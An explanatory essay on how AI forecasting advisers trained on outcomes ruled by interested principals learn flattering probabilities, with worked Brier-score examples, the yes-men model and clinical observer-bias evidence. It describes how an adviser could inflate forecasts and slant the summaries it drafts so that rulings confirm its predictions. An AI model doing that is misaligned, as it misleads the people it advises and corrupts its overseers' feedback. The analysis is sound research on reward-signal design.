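# When the person an AI advises also decides whether its predictions came true

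## Why an adviser is graded on outcomes, and who says what the outcome was

An AI system that advises people on decisions has to predict things like how long a piece of work will take, whether a customer will renew a contract, or how a court will decide. Its developers can judge it by asking the people it advises whether the answers were good, or by waiting to see which predictions came true. The second method requires someone to say what happened. When the predictions concern a company's own plans, that someone is often the person who asked for the advice.

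Suppose a chief executive asks an AI system whether her company's new billing software will ship by 30 June next year. The system puts the probability at 30%, but she still tells her board to expect a summer release. By 30 June, the engineers have given two friendly customers a version without the invoicing module. Somebody has to record whether the software shipped on time, and the chief executive will do it unless someone has arranged otherwise.

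The chief executive is the *principal*, the person or body that the AI advises and that acts on the advice. The AI system is the *adviser*, and the probability it states is a *forecast*. The *resolver* officially decides whether the event happened. The resolver's recorded answer, the *ruling*, can be yes, no or void, and a void question doesn't count toward the score. A careful company would have written *resolution criteria* beforehand, which are rules on what counts as shipping, by what date and on what evidence. This company had none, so two customers and a missing module could be recorded as a yes or a no. The chief executive has also made a promise to her board, which makes her an *interested resolver*, one who gains or loses from the ruling. An auditor who had no stake in the ruling, and whom she could neither instruct nor punish for it, would be an *independent resolver*.

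Grading on outcomes means waiting to see when the software ships. Having her rate the forecast on the day she gets it would be quicker, but her rating could then reflect only how well argued the answer looks and how well it fits what she already believes. If principals tend to prefer hearing 80% to hearing 30% about projects they favour, and a developer trains the adviser to earn high ratings, the training will push forecasts up regardless of the evidence.

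### Scoring a forecast

The most common grade is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability and the ruling, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. The adviser's 30% on the billing software scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if the ruling is no and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it is yes. An adviser that answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

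The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula for grading forecasts under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. To see why, let q be the adviser's true probability and p the probability it states. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, and the term before it is zero only when p equals q. If q is 0.3, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21, a forecast of 0% has 0.30, and a forecast of 80% has 0.46. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, gives the general definition that a rule is strictly proper if the honest report does better on average than every other report, whatever the true probabilities are. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is also strictly proper. Its penalty for a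 confident wrong forecast has no upper limit, whereas the Brier score on a yes-or-no question never exceeds 1.

A single score is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu et al. (2026), notes that calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, exists only in aggregate. About 30% of the events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 70% will not happen, so a June release would not prove that 30% was a bad forecast. The grade becomes informative only over many rulings, and a consistent bias in the rulings can affect the grade with each one.

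### Prendergast's yes men

The economics paper *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studies a human version of this problem by asking why subordinates conform to their supervisors' opinions. It attributes the pressure to conform to the firm's need to get workers to make an effort, so the pressure can arise even when the boss isn't vain and the worker isn't timid.

The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* restates the model with three quantities. Let X be the true figure the boss wants to know, such as the number of months the billing software will take. An engineer can study the problem and produce an estimate S, which has less error the harder she works. The boss has his own rougher estimate, B. If nobody ever learns more about X than these two estimates, the boss can compare S only with B, so he has to pay the engineer according to how close her estimate is to his.

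This works up to a point. Suppose the boss's estimate has a standard error of 4 months, the engineer's has one of 3 months if she coasts and 1 month if she works, and their errors are unrelated. The average squared gap between the two estimates is then 16 + 9 = 25 if she coasts and 16 + 1 = 17 if she works. Effort earns her more because it moves her estimate closer to the truth, and the boss's estimate is also scattered around the truth. But if she learns that the boss expects ten months, she can answer ten and close the gap to zero without doing any study. Even if she has done the study and it points to sixteen, she still earns more by answering ten.

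Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, so that workers keep their reasons to be honest, and that the pressure to conform tends to centralise decisions. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a firm can get both effort and truthful reports with a well-designed contract, which they called an integrity contract. Their result limits Prendergast's claim as a general theorem, but it doesn't help a firm that simply pays for agreement.

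*Why Yes Men* raises a different objection, which is that bosses with yes-men around them usually make their opinions plain. In the model, a sensible boss would hide his estimate until the last possible moment, because once the engineer knows it, the pay scheme gives the engineer no reason to work. The post suggests that real bosses may be displaying dominance, or may have bosses of their own who take disagreement between a manager and his staff as a sign that the manager is a fool. Both explanations would also apply to a chief executive with a board above her. It may also be impractical to hide the estimate from an AI adviser, because the project plan, the budget request and the wording of the question can all show what the principal expects.

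All of this assumes that nobody learns X later. Economists use the term subjective evaluation for pay that depends on somebody's opinion of the work, and their models usually assume that nobody can observe the facts. In *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (2022), for instance, neither the firm nor the worker can observe how well the project performed, so each forms an opinion from a private signal. If X does become known, the boss no longer has a reason to pay for agreement with his own guess. When everyone can see that the software shipped after sixteen months, he can pay the worker for an estimate close to sixteen. Knowing that the boss guessed ten then helps the worker only as far as it is evidence about the real date. Grading on outcomes therefore looks like a cure for yes-men, and a forecast with a date attached looks like an ideal case for it, because the date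 always arrives.

### Training forecasting models on outcomes

Developers already use *outcome-based training* on language models, rewarding forecasts that match what a resolver later ruled to have happened. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), an early demonstration, used 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones, all with true-or-false answers. Its best system, an ensemble of seven training runs, reached a Brier score of 0.190 and made $52 in simulated bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events.

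Waiting for events to happen is slow, so most groups use the recent past. A language model's knowledge stops at the date of its last training data, and developers can ask it about later events whose outcomes are already known, provided they keep later news away from it. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) froze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and generated yes-or-no questions from it about events due in the following days or weeks, which yielded 5,120 training examples in politics, economics and business. The forecasting company Mantic generated about 10,000 questions in a similar way, described in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) instead took 2,113 questions from Polymarket, and kept only those on which the market price was still between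 10% and 90% at the cutoff. *FutureWorld* (2026), by contrast, has its agents forecast questions that are still open and rewards them once the answers are known.

The quality of the questions matters even when they are about public events. *Curating the Future* reports that training a model on raw questions generated from daily news made it worse, and that it improved only after careful curation of the questions.

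The reward is usually the negative Brier score or the logarithmic score. Commonly, the model makes several separate attempts at the same question, each ending in a probability. The training program scores each attempt against the ruling, subtracts the group's average, and makes above-average attempts more likely in future. Suppose four attempts at the billing question end in 20%, 30%, 50% and 80%, and the ruling is no. The Brier rewards are −0.04, −0.09, −0.25 and −0.64, which average −0.255. Relative to that average, the 20% attempt gets +0.215 and the 80% attempt gets −0.385, so training moves the model towards the reasoning that led to low probabilities.

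A common version of the procedure also divides each result by the spread of scores within the group. Ye and colleagues prove that this division can give the best reward to a probability other than the true one, so the scoring rule no longer reliably rewards honest forecasts. In their experiments, the division made forecasts score worse, mainly because they were less well calibrated, while the model picked the right outcome about as often as before.

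The reported gains are substantial but uneven. Turtel and colleagues tested their model on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Training cut its Brier score from 0.247, hardly better than answering 50% every time, to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 without this training. Mantic reports its results on a Metaculus scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised an open model from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Without the background research that Mantic's system normally supplies, the model gained only 3 points.

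Afifi and colleagues' training cut the model's calibration error by 31%, and the model finished just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.254 against 0.256. But a constant 50% would have scored slightly better on the same questions, at 0.25, and the market's prices scored 0.189. The researchers had withheld those prices from the models and left out questions that traders considered settled, which made the test hard. Even so, the result is much clearer evidence of better calibration than of an ability to predict events. Xu et al. warn more generally that when the reward depends on a single realised outcome, training can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome.

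### When the question is about the principal's own plans

The questions in these projects are mostly about public events, and outsiders resolve them. Polymarket's own process resolves its questions, although people with bets on a question can take part in that process. Turtel and colleagues used a second language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which took no part in the training. It read news from after the cutoff and never saw the forecasts, and the researchers discarded any question it could not resolve with high confidence. They argue that under this arrangement a mistaken ruling adds noise but does not give the forecaster a reward that depends on its own output.

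The argument is sound, but it covers only one of the two things that can go wrong. A resolver who never sees the forecasts can still be biased towards answering yes, and a model can learn that bias as easily as it learns a fact about the world. Turtel and colleagues list bias in automated resolution among the limits of their work. The problem stays small in their setting because the resolver has no stake in how a court case or an election turned out, and because many independent reports describe the result.

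The chief executive with the billing software has none of these safeguards. She has a stake in the outcome, and she has read the forecast and may remember being annoyed by it. The evidence is in her company's release notes and in emails from two customers, where no outsider will look for it. There are also far fewer questions about a company's plans than the thousands in a training set, and if she rules on all of them, her biases won't cancel out as the errors of many independent resolvers might. Discarding the doubtful cases would help, but it may exclude much of what she wants advice about, such as half-finished releases and partly met targets.

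Grading by her ruling is better than grading by her first reaction to the forecast, because the facts partly constrain the ruling. In June she knows things that nobody knew a year earlier, and she can hardly record that the project shipped if the company has cancelled it. But when the facts leave her room to choose, her choice affects the training scores. If she rules yes on the two-customer release, the four attempts in the earlier example change places, and the 80% attempt now gets +0.315 while the 20% attempt gets −0.285, even though the engineers delivered exactly the same software.

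Let z be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and let r be 1 if the principal rules that it happened and 0 if she rules that it did not. An adviser who forecasts probability p is scored (p − r)², which depends on her ruling and not directly on z. Because the scoring rule is proper with respect to r, the best forecast is the probability that she rules yes. This matches the probability of the event only when her rulings follow the events. Where she rules by what she expected or hoped for, r plays the same role as the boss's guess B in Prendergast's model, and the score rewards the adviser for her approval, even though it arrives a year later and is called an outcome.

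## How the principal's rulings change the adviser's best answer

What the principal does between asking the question and recording the answer determines how far a forecast of the principal's ruling differs from a forecast of the event. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on how prediction markets settle their bets, points out that a wrong ruling misstates a fact and also changes which traders get the money. Similarly, a wrong ruling in outcome-based training changes which lines of reasoning the training reinforces.

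Suppose the chief executive with the billing software has 100 large customer contracts up for renewal by 31 March, and the adviser must predict whether each customer will renew. Each has a true probability of 40% of renewing, meaning that nobody could make a better estimate from the information the adviser has. On average, 40 will renew. The chief executive has told investors that customers are staying, so she wants every question to resolve as yes. If she ruled according to the facts, the adviser's best answer would be 40% for each customer.

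### Where the principal can decide the result

The principal can affect the result at six points, and only one of them is her ruling on a doubtful case.

| Point of control | What the chief executive might do | What happens to the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | Ask about the customers she expects to keep and leave out those she expects to lose | The score comes from the friendlier cases, and the adviser gets little practice on bad news |
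| Wording the questions | Ask whether a customer will "stay with us" instead of whether it will sign for another 12 months | The forecast covers a looser event, and she has more room to interpret it later |
| Controlling the evidence | Rely on the sales team's notes and never ask for the signed contracts | Fewer failures come to light |
| Judging the borderline case | Count a three-month extension as a renewal | Some failures become successes |
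| Choosing when to rule | Record a yes on the day a customer signs, and treat the rest as still in talks | Yes rulings reach the training data before no rulings do |
| Voiding | Throw out a question because the customer has a new owner | Some failures drop out of the score |

The principal's choice of questions can make the adviser's overall grade misleading, though it gives the adviser no reason to misstate its probability on the questions she does ask. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Brier scores, where lower is better, depend heavily on how uncertain the questions are. A forecaster who knows only that 5% of such events happen, and says 5% every time, has an expected score of 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for one who says 50% on coin tosses. A principal who asks mostly about near-certain renewals will therefore make almost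 any adviser look skilled.

Medical researchers have measured a similar effect in studies of diagnostic tests. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe an analysis of 31 meta-analyses. Compared with studies that took every eligible patient in turn, studies that left room to choose patients tended to overestimate the test's accuracy by 50%.

The wording of a question changes which event the adviser is predicting. If 60% of customers will "stay with us" in some loose sense, then 60% is an honest answer to that question. Problems arise if the chief executive reads it as an answer about 12-month contracts, or if she decides what "stay" means only after 31 March. Her control over the evidence matters mainly when evidence is missing and she has to decide how to rule. Recording a yes then has the same effect as being lenient in borderline cases, and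 declaring the question void has the same effect as voiding it for any other reason.

### Leniency

Let *p* now stand for the true probability that the event happens, and *f* for the adviser's stated forecast. Suppose the principal rules yes with probability *a* if the event happened and with probability *b* if it did not. If the principal always ruled correctly, *a* would be 1 and *b* would be 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes automatic graders of language models in the same way, with one error rate for accepting wrong answers and another for rejecting right ones.

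The probability *q* that the principal rules yes is

q = ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p.

Because the Brier score is proper, *q* is also the best forecast, and any other forecast *f* raises the adviser's average penalty per question by (f − q)².

Suppose the chief executive hardly ever overlooks a real renewal, so *a* is 0.98. But she counts about a third of the failures as renewals, because a short extension or a friendly email is enough for her, so *b* is 0.35. Then *q* = 0.35 + 0.63 × 0.4 = 0.602. Of the 100 customers, she records about 60 as renewed, although only 40 did renew. An adviser that honestly answers 40% scores worse than one that answers 60%, by (0.602 − 0.4)², or about 0.041 per question.

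That difference matters because Brier scores occupy a narrow range. The honest adviser averages about 0.280 and the inflated one about 0.240, where lower is better. An adviser that answered 50% to everything would score 0.25, so if the chief executive chose between advisers by their scores, she would replace the accurate, honest adviser with one that knew nothing about her customers.

Leniency also distorts low probabilities more than high ones. With the same values of *a* and *b*, the best forecast for a customer who has an 80% chance of renewing is 85%, which is close enough for most purposes. For a customer with a 20% chance it is 48%, and for a customer who is certain to leave it is 35%. The adviser therefore understates the risk of losing a customer most when that risk is highest, which is when she most needs a warning.

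If she knew *a* and *b*, she could calculate the true 40% from the adviser's 60%. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) builds a similar correction into the score. But if she knew she was counting a third of her failures as successes, she would probably stop.

### Voiding and late rulings

Now suppose the chief executive never records a failure as a success, but voids half of the failures. She can usually find a reason, such as a customer's new owner or a freeze on all its spending, and she may feel that the case was not a fair test of the forecast. All 40 renewals count towards the score, but only 30 of the 60 failures do. Of the 70 questions that count, 40 end in a yes, so the best forecast on them is about 0.57.

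If she voids a fraction *v* of the failures and none of the successes, the best forecast is

p / [p + (1 − v)(1 − p)].

The best forecast rises towards 1 as *v* does. If she voided half of the renewals as well, it would go back to 0.4, so a void rule does no harm to the forecasts as long as it removes successes and failures at the same rate. A difference between those rates is therefore more worrying than a high number of voids.

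*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains why this happens with any proper scoring rule. If an evaluator multiplies the score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the rule stops being proper. The best forecast is then each outcome's true probability times its weight, rescaled so that the total is 1. Here successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of ½, so the true probabilities of 40% and 60% become 0.4 and 0.3, which rescale to 57% and 43%.

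The researchers were concerned with public judgements of forecasters, which tend to come after a financial crash or an earthquake. In a simulation with 10,000 observations, they compared an ideal forecaster with one who deliberately aimed too high by 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. Over all the cases, the ideal forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the other had 6.96. When the researchers kept only the highest 5% of outcomes, the ideal forecaster's error was 2.12 and the other's was 1.61. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters who are judged only after a disaster can exaggerate the risk of disasters freely, because nobody counts the false alarms. The chief executive who voids failures gives the adviser the same kind of incentive to exaggerate the chance of success.

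Excluding unclear cases can make a test look more accurate, even when nobody chooses which cases to exclude by their outcome. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of CT scans of the heart's arteries in which some stretches of artery were unreadable. When the analysts counted these against the scan, its accuracy was 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Other ways of handling them, including leaving them out, gave figures between 0.96 and 0.99.

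Delayed rulings can have the same effect as voiding. Suppose the chief executive records each renewal on the day the customer signs, but leaves half of the failures open because talks are continuing. If the developers collect their training data in April, they will find 40 yes rulings and 30 no rulings, just as if she had voided the other 30. The missing rulings may still arrive, so the damage depends on whether the developers wait for them.

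Paleka and colleagues found a related fault in public collections of forecasting questions. Someone could have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A test assembled in 2025 from questions with known answers could include that question only if the answer was no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026. In one collection, the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions could be inferred this way, and in another, at least 10%. They propose including only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of collection. A company could apply the same rule by leaving out every renewal question, including those already ruled yes, until the deadline has passed and it has had time to rule on all of them.

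The effects of these habits also add up. If the chief executive is as lenient as in the earlier example and then voids half of the cases she would otherwise record as a no, neither step would seem outrageous to her. Together, though, they raise the best forecast to 0.602 / (0.602 + 0.199), or about 0.75, even though the customers' true probability of renewing is still 0.4.

### Loyalty to the forecast

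So far, her ruling has not depended on the adviser's forecast. But she has read the forecast, and she may have repeated it to investors or hired people because of it, so it could affect her ruling. Suppose she records every real renewal correctly, but records a failure as a renewal with a probability equal to the forecast. If the adviser said 90%, she interprets 90% of the failures as renewals, and if it said 10%, only 10%.

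The probability of a yes ruling is now p + (1 − p)f, and the probability of a no ruling is (1 − p)(1 − f). The expected Brier score is therefore

[p + (1 − p)f](1 − f)² + (1 − p)(1 − f)f².

Both parts contain the factor (1 − f). Taking it out and simplifying what remains gives

(1 − f)[p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f].

If the adviser forecasts 1, the first factor is zero, so the score is zero, which is perfect. If it forecasts less than 1, the first factor is positive. When *p* is above 0, the term p(1 − f) is then also positive, and (1 − p)f can't be negative, so the expected score is worse than perfect. A forecast of 100% is therefore the only best answer for any event that could happen, whether the chance is 40% or 1%. It always gets a perfect score because it leads the principal to rule yes every time. If *p* is exactly 0, forecasts of 0 and 1 tie for a perfect score.

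For the customers with a 40% chance of renewing, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.288, a forecast of 60% has 0.208, and a forecast of 80% has 0.112. Lower scores are better, so the adviser does better the more it exaggerates.

Ordinary retraining leads to the same place even if the adviser never works out how its forecasts affect her. Suppose the adviser forecasts 40% in the first year. The chief executive rules yes on 40% of the cases because the customers renewed, and on a further 24% out of loyalty to the forecast, so her record shows 64%. The developers train the adviser to match that record, and next year it forecasts 64%. She then rules yes on 78% of the cases, and if the cycle continues, the figures after that are 87% and 92%. Each round closes 40% of the remaining gap to 100%. Whenever the developers compare the forecasts with her record, the forecasts look too low,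 so a conscientious developer would conclude that they should go up.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study the general case in which a forecast influences the outcome it is scored against. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches the probability of the outcome once the forecast has been stated. They show that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point, even under a proper scoring rule.

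A milder kind of loyalty shows the difference. Suppose the adviser states a probability f of success, and the chief executive calls a failure a success with probability f/2. The chance of a yes ruling is then 0.4 + 0.3f. An adviser that developers repeatedly retrain on her past rulings will settle at the fixed point, 57%. An adviser that also accounts for its own effect on her will do slightly better by stating 62.5%.

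Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as honest because the forecasts they study change the event itself, as when a newspaper's prediction of a bank run leads readers to withdraw their money. Here, the chief executive's customers don't know what the adviser said, and the forecast changes only what she writes down about them. A forecast of 57% would therefore be wrong about her customers even though it accurately predicted her rulings.

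No real principal follows such an exact rule, but experimental evidence suggests that people's judgements move towards what a model has told them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some workers saw labels suggested by a language model, and others worked without them. The researchers then took the majority's labels as the correct answers and graded the model's suggestions against them using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong labels.

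The same GPT-4 suggestions scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen the suggestions. Llama 3.1's suggestions went from 0.44 to 0.79. The workers who saw suggestions were no more careless than the others, since they failed the attention checks about as often, and they generally reported more confidence in their answers.

These workers had nothing to gain from agreeing with the model. But they weren't experts, the researchers had deliberately chosen an ambiguous task, and the suggestions appeared right next to the text. A chief executive rules on a renewal months after reading the forecast and knows far more about the customer, so we can't assume the effect would be the same size for her. The experiment does show that a model's grade can rise sharply without the model improving or anyone cheating.

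Doctors have names for both versions of this problem. Pavlou and colleagues call it diagnostic review bias when the person reading the definitive test already knows the result of the test under study and may search harder for disease because of it. Incorporation bias arises when the result under study forms part of the definitive diagnosis. For example, one study of scans for blocked brain shunts treated the surgeons' decision to operate as the correct answer, although they had seen those scans before deciding.

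Hiding the forecast from the person who rules on the outcome would keep them from favoring it, but it would not make their ruling accurate. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for infections at the roots of teeth, distinguishes independence from accuracy. An expert who reads a three-dimensional scan without seeing the ordinary X-ray gives an independent verdict, but such scans detect only 89% to 91% of the disease that tissue samples confirm.

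### Random error and interested error

A resolver can also make simple mistakes, such as misreading a date or overlooking a misfiled contract. These errors are random if they are unrelated to what the principal wants or what the adviser forecast. An adviser learns very different things from random errors than from interested errors, which follow the principal's wishes.

Paleka and colleagues analyse random error by assuming that each ruling has the same chance η of being wrong. The probability of a yes ruling is then η + (1 − 2η)p, which is the leniency formula with *a* = 1 − η and *b* = η. Earlier work on automated resolution by some of the same researchers reported error rates between 1% and 5%. At 5%, the best forecast for a 40% event is 41%. As long as most rulings are right, random errors pull every forecast towards 50% but never past it.

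Because the chief executive is lenient, about 22% of her rulings are wrong, and in nearly all of those she has recorded a failure as a renewal. Since the errors lean in the direction she prefers, the best forecast is 60%, whereas it would be 44% if she made the same number of errors at random. An auditor who reported only her error rate would miss this difference.

Random error still makes good and bad advisers harder to tell apart, so a company needs more questions to compare them. It is a particular problem for the logarithmic score, because a few wrong rulings can dominate the average. Paleka and colleagues work through a case in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 5% of the rulings flipped, a forecaster who never goes below about 9% or above about 91% gets a better average than one who always states the true probability. An adviser can thus learn from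 random error to avoid extreme forecasts, but random error gives it no reason to care what the principal hopes for.

Interested error does give the adviser such a reason. Suppose the chief executive also asks about things she fears, such as whether a competitor will win a certain contract, and that these also have a true probability of 0.4. Her bias now runs the other way. She accepts only 65% of the competitor's real wins, and in 2% of the other cases she records a win that didn't happen. The best forecast is 0.02 + 0.63 × 0.4, or about 27%. The adviser therefore does best by saying 60% about an event she wants and 27% about an equally likely event she fears. The gap of 33 percentage points measures flattery, because it reflects her wishes and no difference in how likely the events are.

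An adviser that reads the principal's plans and correspondence will usually be able to tell which events she wants. If it couldn't, and she asked equally often about events she wanted and events she didn't, its best answer would be about 44% for every event. Her bias would then work like random error.

Researchers have drawn a similar distinction in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program or a second model checks a language model's answers and rewards the correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the field, calls a grader's error random if it depends only on whether the answer was really correct, and systematic if it depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger a systematic error by producing that feature, but it can't trigger a random one. Loyalty to the forecast closely fits the description of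 a systematic error, because a high forecast is the feature that produces the mistaken yes. The adviser can't trigger an error caused by leniency, but it can predict one from the question.

In controlled experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic errors could slow training, stop it at a mediocre level or make performance collapse. Earlier studies could explain the effect of random flips from their overall rate alone. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) draws the same conclusion from similar arithmetic experiments, in which the harm depended on the pattern of the errors rather than their number.

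*Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures a grader by the rate at which it accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, which is *a* − *b* in the notation used here. According to the paper's model, as long as this difference is above zero, errors mainly slow learning down and don't change where it ends up. This encouraging result does not carry over to forecasts, even though the difference for the chief executive's rulings would be 0.63, well above zero.

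But the result applies to answers that are either right or wrong, like the solution to a sum, where the right answer still earns more on average than a wrong one. A forecast can be anywhere between 0% and 100%, and her leniency moves the adviser's best answer from 40% to 60%. A company that checks only whether its principal's rulings are better than chance can therefore end up with an adviser thoroughly trained to give the wrong probabilities.

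### Flattery without bad faith

None of these calculations requires the chief executive to lie. She could arrive at *b* = 0.35 by consistently applying a rule that seems reasonable to her, for example that any customer still paying on 1 April has renewed. She might count a spoken promise because she has known the customer for ten years. She might void a question about a customer with a new owner because she thinks no adviser could have foreseen the sale. But she might not have thought to void it if the customer had signed anyway.

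The adviser doesn't need bad intentions, just as the workers in Prendergast's model needn't be timid. If attempts that dwell on a long relationship and a confident account manager tend to end in higher forecasts, and higher forecasts score better, training will reinforce that kind of reasoning, even if it includes no plan to please the principal.

The adviser can also sway the ruling more directly if it helps write the account of what happened. Many companies use AI systems to summarise correspondence and draft reports, so the system that forecast a renewal in the autumn may also write the summary that the chief executive relies on when she rules in April. Suppose the customer has asked for three more months. The system could write that the customer extended its contract while it reviews its options, or that the customer declined to renew and needs time to move its data. Both might be fair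 descriptions of the same emails, but the chief executive would probably rule differently on them.

If the developers use the adviser's forecasting score to train its summaries as well as its forecasts, they will reinforce summaries that bring the principal's ruling closer to the forecast. The adviser then gains by making a confident forecast in either direction and describing the evidence to match. This could produce false "no" rulings as well as false "yes" rulings, so it wouldn't always suit the principal.

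A milder version can arise without any such training. A system that misread a customer's intentions in the autumn may misread the same customer's emails in the spring, and its summary will then seem to confirm its forecast. Participants in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment were supposed to review the model's suggestions but mostly adopted them. A principal may likewise adopt a well-written summary unless she also looks at the contracts.

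### The principal's own interest in good advice

A sensible objection is that the chief executive has a good reason to rule honestly. She is paying for the adviser because she wants to make better decisions, and if she records failures as successes, she will get worse forecasts and lose money by relying on them.

That reason is strong when she acts on the forecasts often and is harmed by the errors herself. Suppose she decides how many support staff to hire based on how many customers the adviser expects to renew. If it predicts 60 and only 40 renew, she pays staff who have nothing to do, and she finds out within a few months. It also helps if only the developers see her rulings. Ruling that a forecast was wrong then brings her only brief disappointment, and she can rule honestly and still be as cheerful as she likes in public.

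The reason is much weaker when other people judge her by the rulings. Her board can ask to see a record of sixty failures. Recording them hurts her immediately, while the benefit is a somewhat better forecast next year, when someone else may have her job. She may also want the forecasts mainly to persuade a lender or an investor, and for that purpose a forecast of 60% is more useful to her than one of 40%.

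The benefit shrinks further if many companies share one adviser. A principal's honest ruling is then one of, say, 10,000 in the training set, and most of the improvement it brings goes to other companies. Each principal can reason that her own leniency makes no difference, but if they all prefer good news about their own projects, their errors won't cancel out and the adviser will learn to be optimistic with everybody.

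Wanting good advice also protects her only from errors she knows she is making. If she believes that a three-month extension is a renewal, she has no reason to record it as anything else. The adviser's performance won't alert her to the mistake either. After training on her rulings, it forecasts a 60% chance of renewal, and her record shows about 60 renewals out of 100, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated to her.

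To discover the mistake, she needs evidence that doesn't depend on her rulings. She will get it for renewals, because only 40 customers will be paying for a full year, and the company's accounts will show the shortfall whatever she recorded in April. If she had asked whether a reorganisation would improve morale, or whether a partnership would be worthwhile, there might be no such figure, and she could go years without learning that the adviser was telling her what her rulings had taught it to say.

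## How far people with a stake misjudge results

The chief executive's habit of counting about a third of her failures as renewals was an assumption, and a real principal might be stricter or more lenient. The best measurements of this kind of leniency come from clinical trials in which two people judged the same patient and only one knew which treatment the patient had received.

### Assessors who know which treatment a patient received

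In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo or usual care. An assessor then records how each patient did. The assessor is *blinded* if he doesn't know which treatment the patient received. An unblinded assessor may hope or expect that the new treatment works, much as the chief executive hopes her customers will renew.

For *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues looked for trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. They obtained results from 21 trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the trials tested surgery or another procedure, and most of the outcomes required judgement. In nearly all cases both assessors judged the same patients, so differences between patients can't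 explain much of the gap between their verdicts.

The researchers compared the assessors using odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) in the treated group divided by the odds of failure in the comparison group. A ratio below 1 means the treatment helped. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors', which the researchers describe as a 36% exaggeration.

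Suppose blinded assessors find 50 failures among 100 patients in the comparison group and 40 among 100 treated patients, which gives an odds ratio of 0.67. If unblinded assessors agree about the comparison group but find only 30 failures among the treated patients, the odds ratio is 0.43. A net change of ten verdicts out of 200 has then exaggerated the treatment's effect by close to the average amount.

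The 95% confidence interval for the average exaggeration runs from 4% to 57%. The unblinded assessors were more favourable to the new treatment in 15 of the 21 trials, and the ratio in single trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Some of that spread must be chance, since several trials were small. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using the average to correct other results, because assessors' leanings vary unpredictably from trial to trial. They also suspect that many of their assessors were fairly neutral, in which case the bias among assessors with a strong preference would be larger than the average.

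The raw counts are more useful than the 36% figure to someone grading an adviser. The 36% compares two groups of patients, so leniency towards both tends to cancel out. An adviser's score has no comparison group, so any leniency affects it. The unblinded assessors recorded 984 failures where the blinded assessors recorded 1,335, or 26% fewer. They recorded 35% fewer among treated patients and 18% fewer in the comparison group, so they were lenient towards both groups, but more so towards patients on the new treatment.

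If the blinded verdicts were correct, the unblinded assessors were about as lenient towards treated patients as the chief executive was towards her customers. Even the 18% from the comparison group would matter, because a principal who recorded 18% of failures as successes, and made no other mistakes, would raise the best forecast for an event with a 40% chance to 51%. Trials with many failures count most in these totals, though, and blinded assessors make mistakes too.

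Despite the bias, the two assessors gave the same verdict on a median of 78% of patients in the 12 trials with the necessary data. They disagreed on a median of 28% of treated patients and 16% of patients in the comparison group. Reversing the verdicts on a median of 3% of a trial's patients would have removed the exaggeration of the treatment's effect.

Unblinded assessors also exaggerate a treatment's benefit when they rate patients on a scale. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of this research, reports that their ratings favoured the treatment by an average of 0.23 standard deviations more than blinded assessors' ratings did.

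### Expectations, stakes and room for judgement

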